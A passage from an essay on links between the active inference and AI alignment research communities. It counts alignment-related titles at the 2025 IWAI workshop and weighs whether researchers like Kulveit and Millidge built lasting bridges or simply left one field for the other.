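Albarracin's project is more ambitious. The Active Inference Institute's *March 2026 Newsletter* (2026) lists her as a new research fellow working on an "Active Inference Alignment Coalition" of several universities, but it names no members and reports no results. If alignment researchers join, the coalition could become the kind of lasting shared institution that the two communities still mostly lack.

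### Alignment on the active inference programme

The active inference community's main annual meeting gives a more systematic measure. IWAI's *International Workshop on Active Inference* (2025), the programme for Montreal, lists 24 contributed talks and 51 posters, leaving aside invited talks and panels. Here are two ways to count the titles:

| Counting rule | Titles | Share of 75 |
|---|---|---|
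| The title names the alignment of AI systems | 1 | 1.3% |
| The title also counts if it mentions interpretability, explainability, cooperation between agents or people recognising a robot's intentions | 5 | 6.7% |

Only one title meets the strict rule, that of Albert Olweny Okiri's poster on moral influences on reasoning and AI alignment. The rule excludes a poster about "aligning" models with the design of psychological experiments. The looser rule probably includes too many titles, because people work on cooperation and explainability for many reasons other than AI safety.

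Going by titles can also miss relevant work. Hyland and Albarracin's talk on the cost of changing one's mind doesn't count under either rule, though it uses ideas close to those in *Free-Energy Equilibria*.

A count this small is also noisy. If each contribution had a 4% chance of being about alignment, a programme of 75 would have at most one such title about a fifth of the time. The IWAI (2022) programme also had a poster with "Inner and Outer Alignment" in its title, so there is no clear sign that alignment work at the workshop is growing. The workshop itself grew from 54 papers and 145 authors in 2024 to 76 papers and 200 authors in 2025, according to VERSES's *Reflections on International Workshop on Active Inference 2025* (2025).

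The programme gives no affiliations for talks and posters, so alignment researchers can only be counted by name. At least five contributors had already co-written a paper on alignment or one for an alignment workshop: Hyland, Da Costa, Heins, Friston and Adam Safron. Hyland came from neither field, and the other four are active inference researchers. Kulveit, Gavenčiak, Rosas, Baltieri and Leventov do not appear in the programme. The people who connected the two fields at this meeting were mostly active inference researchers who had taken an interest in alignment, and alignment researchers had not made the opposite move.

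The call for papers for the 2026 meeting is only indirect evidence. Lanillos names five invited speakers from neuroscience, cognitive science, AI and robotics, and none of the nine organisers is from an alignment organisation. A call for papers doesn't show what people submitted, so it can't be used for a count like the one for 2025.

Alignment meetings seem to have even less active inference. The *London Alignment Workshop* page features six speakers and lists model evaluations, interpretability, robustness and governance as key issues. None of the six is known for active inference, though one, Marius Hobbhahn, is from Apollo Research, which Millidge, a former active inference researcher, helped to found.

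According to *Apply now to Human-Aligned AI Summer School 2025* (2025), Kulveit spoke at a summer school on alignment in 2025 alongside people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the Cooperative AI Foundation. A list of speakers is rougher evidence than a full programme, and Kulveit may not have talked about active inference. He was probably there as an alignment researcher rather than as a representative of active inference.

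### The case for a lasting bridge

Both communities are small enough for a few people to make a difference. If two groups have no contact, one person who knows both can pass on ideas, introduce collaborators and explain each side's terms to the other. This can count as bringing the communities closer even if fewer than a tenth of the talks at IWAI are about alignment.

A chain of collaborations also extends well beyond Kulveit. His group worked with Hyland, Da Costa and Heins in 2024. Hyland then worked with Albarracin, who co-chaired IWAI in 2025 and announced her alignment coalition the next year. The later steps didn't need Kulveit's involvement, as we would expect if the connection he started were becoming independent of him.

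But the order of these events doesn't prove that each one caused the next. IWAI describes Albarracin as an ethics expert at VERSES, so she may well have become interested in alignment without Hyland's influence.

It may also be too early to judge the exchange. The joint papers date from 2024, and researchers often need several years to test a theory, find funding and train students who know both subjects. ACS still exists, PIBBSS has continued for several years, and Pang's project suggests that newcomers are still bringing the free energy principle to alignment. On this view, small numbers like those in 2025 are to be expected in the early years of a successful exchange.

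### The case for departures

Millidge's career supports the view that people mostly left one field for the other. He stopped publishing on active inference, which lost one of its best internal critics. He then wrote about alignment with a completely separate group of people, but left that field too after less than a year.

He also had little reason to stay in touch. Conjecture probably valued his general skills more than his old theory, so keeping up with that theory would have taken time away from his new job. PIBBSS has a similar problem, because it measures success partly by how many people make a career in AI safety.

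There is no clear case of someone leaving an alignment job to become an active inference researcher, and Kulveit never left alignment. Most of the meetings on both subjects produced no public results.

The two communities may also disagree about which systems matter. The chairs of IWAI wrote in their welcome to the 2025 meeting that generative AI was running into "fundamental limitations" and that approaches such as active inference would become more relevant. Most alignment researchers expect generative models to keep improving, and they study those models because people already use them. Someone who sees active inference as a replacement for language models has less reason to attend a workshop on interpreting them, and an alignment researcher who expects language models to keep improving has less reason to attend IWAI.

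One prominent researcher left active inference, but the number of authors at the field's main meeting grew by 38% in a year, so it would be an exaggeration to say that people are leaving in large numbers. The evidence for departures mainly shows that Millidge's move left no lasting connection between the two communities. It is much less relevant to Kulveit, who built more contact between them than Millidge did without leaving his field.

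### Would the contact have happened anyway?

Alignment researchers could read about predictive processing before any of these moves. In 2017 the blog Slate Star Codex, which many of them follow, published a long review of Andy Clark's book *Surfing Uncertainty*. On AXRP, Kulveit still recommended the book as probably the best introduction of its length.

The Alignment Forum's entry *Free Energy Principle* describes active inference as a rival to reinforcement learning in which agents' beliefs are easier to interpret, and suggests building groups of cooperating agents as another way to think about alignment. LessWrong's version cites work Millidge did before his move, so readers could have learned about it even if he had stayed at Oxford. However, the entry's editors may include people who already worked on both subjects.

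Researchers with no known connection to the movers have also combined the fields. In *A Framework for Inherently Safer AGI through Language-Mediated Active Inference*, Wen (2025) proposes a system that represents its beliefs in ordinary language so that people can inspect them. Wen, who works at IBM, argues that building safety into a system's design is better than interpreting the system afterwards. But written beliefs help only if they guide what the system does, and testing that would probably require the same interpretability methods that the design is supposed to make less necessary.

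Funding may also explain some of the contact between the two communities. ARIA supported both Rosas and Pang, and a funder looking for mathematical approaches to AI safety could attract active inference researchers even if nobody had moved between the fields first.

The moves probably mattered most for particular collaborations. Without Kulveit's interest in active inference, *Free-Energy Equilibria* would probably not exist, and Gavenčiak might never have worked with Friston and Da Costa. Wen's paper and the forum entry seem much less likely to have depended on anyone changing jobs. One could test the effect of the moves by comparing active inference with an equally popular theory of the brain that nobody brought into alignment. If alignment researchers discuss that theory about as often and write as many joint papers with its supporters, the individual moves made little difference.
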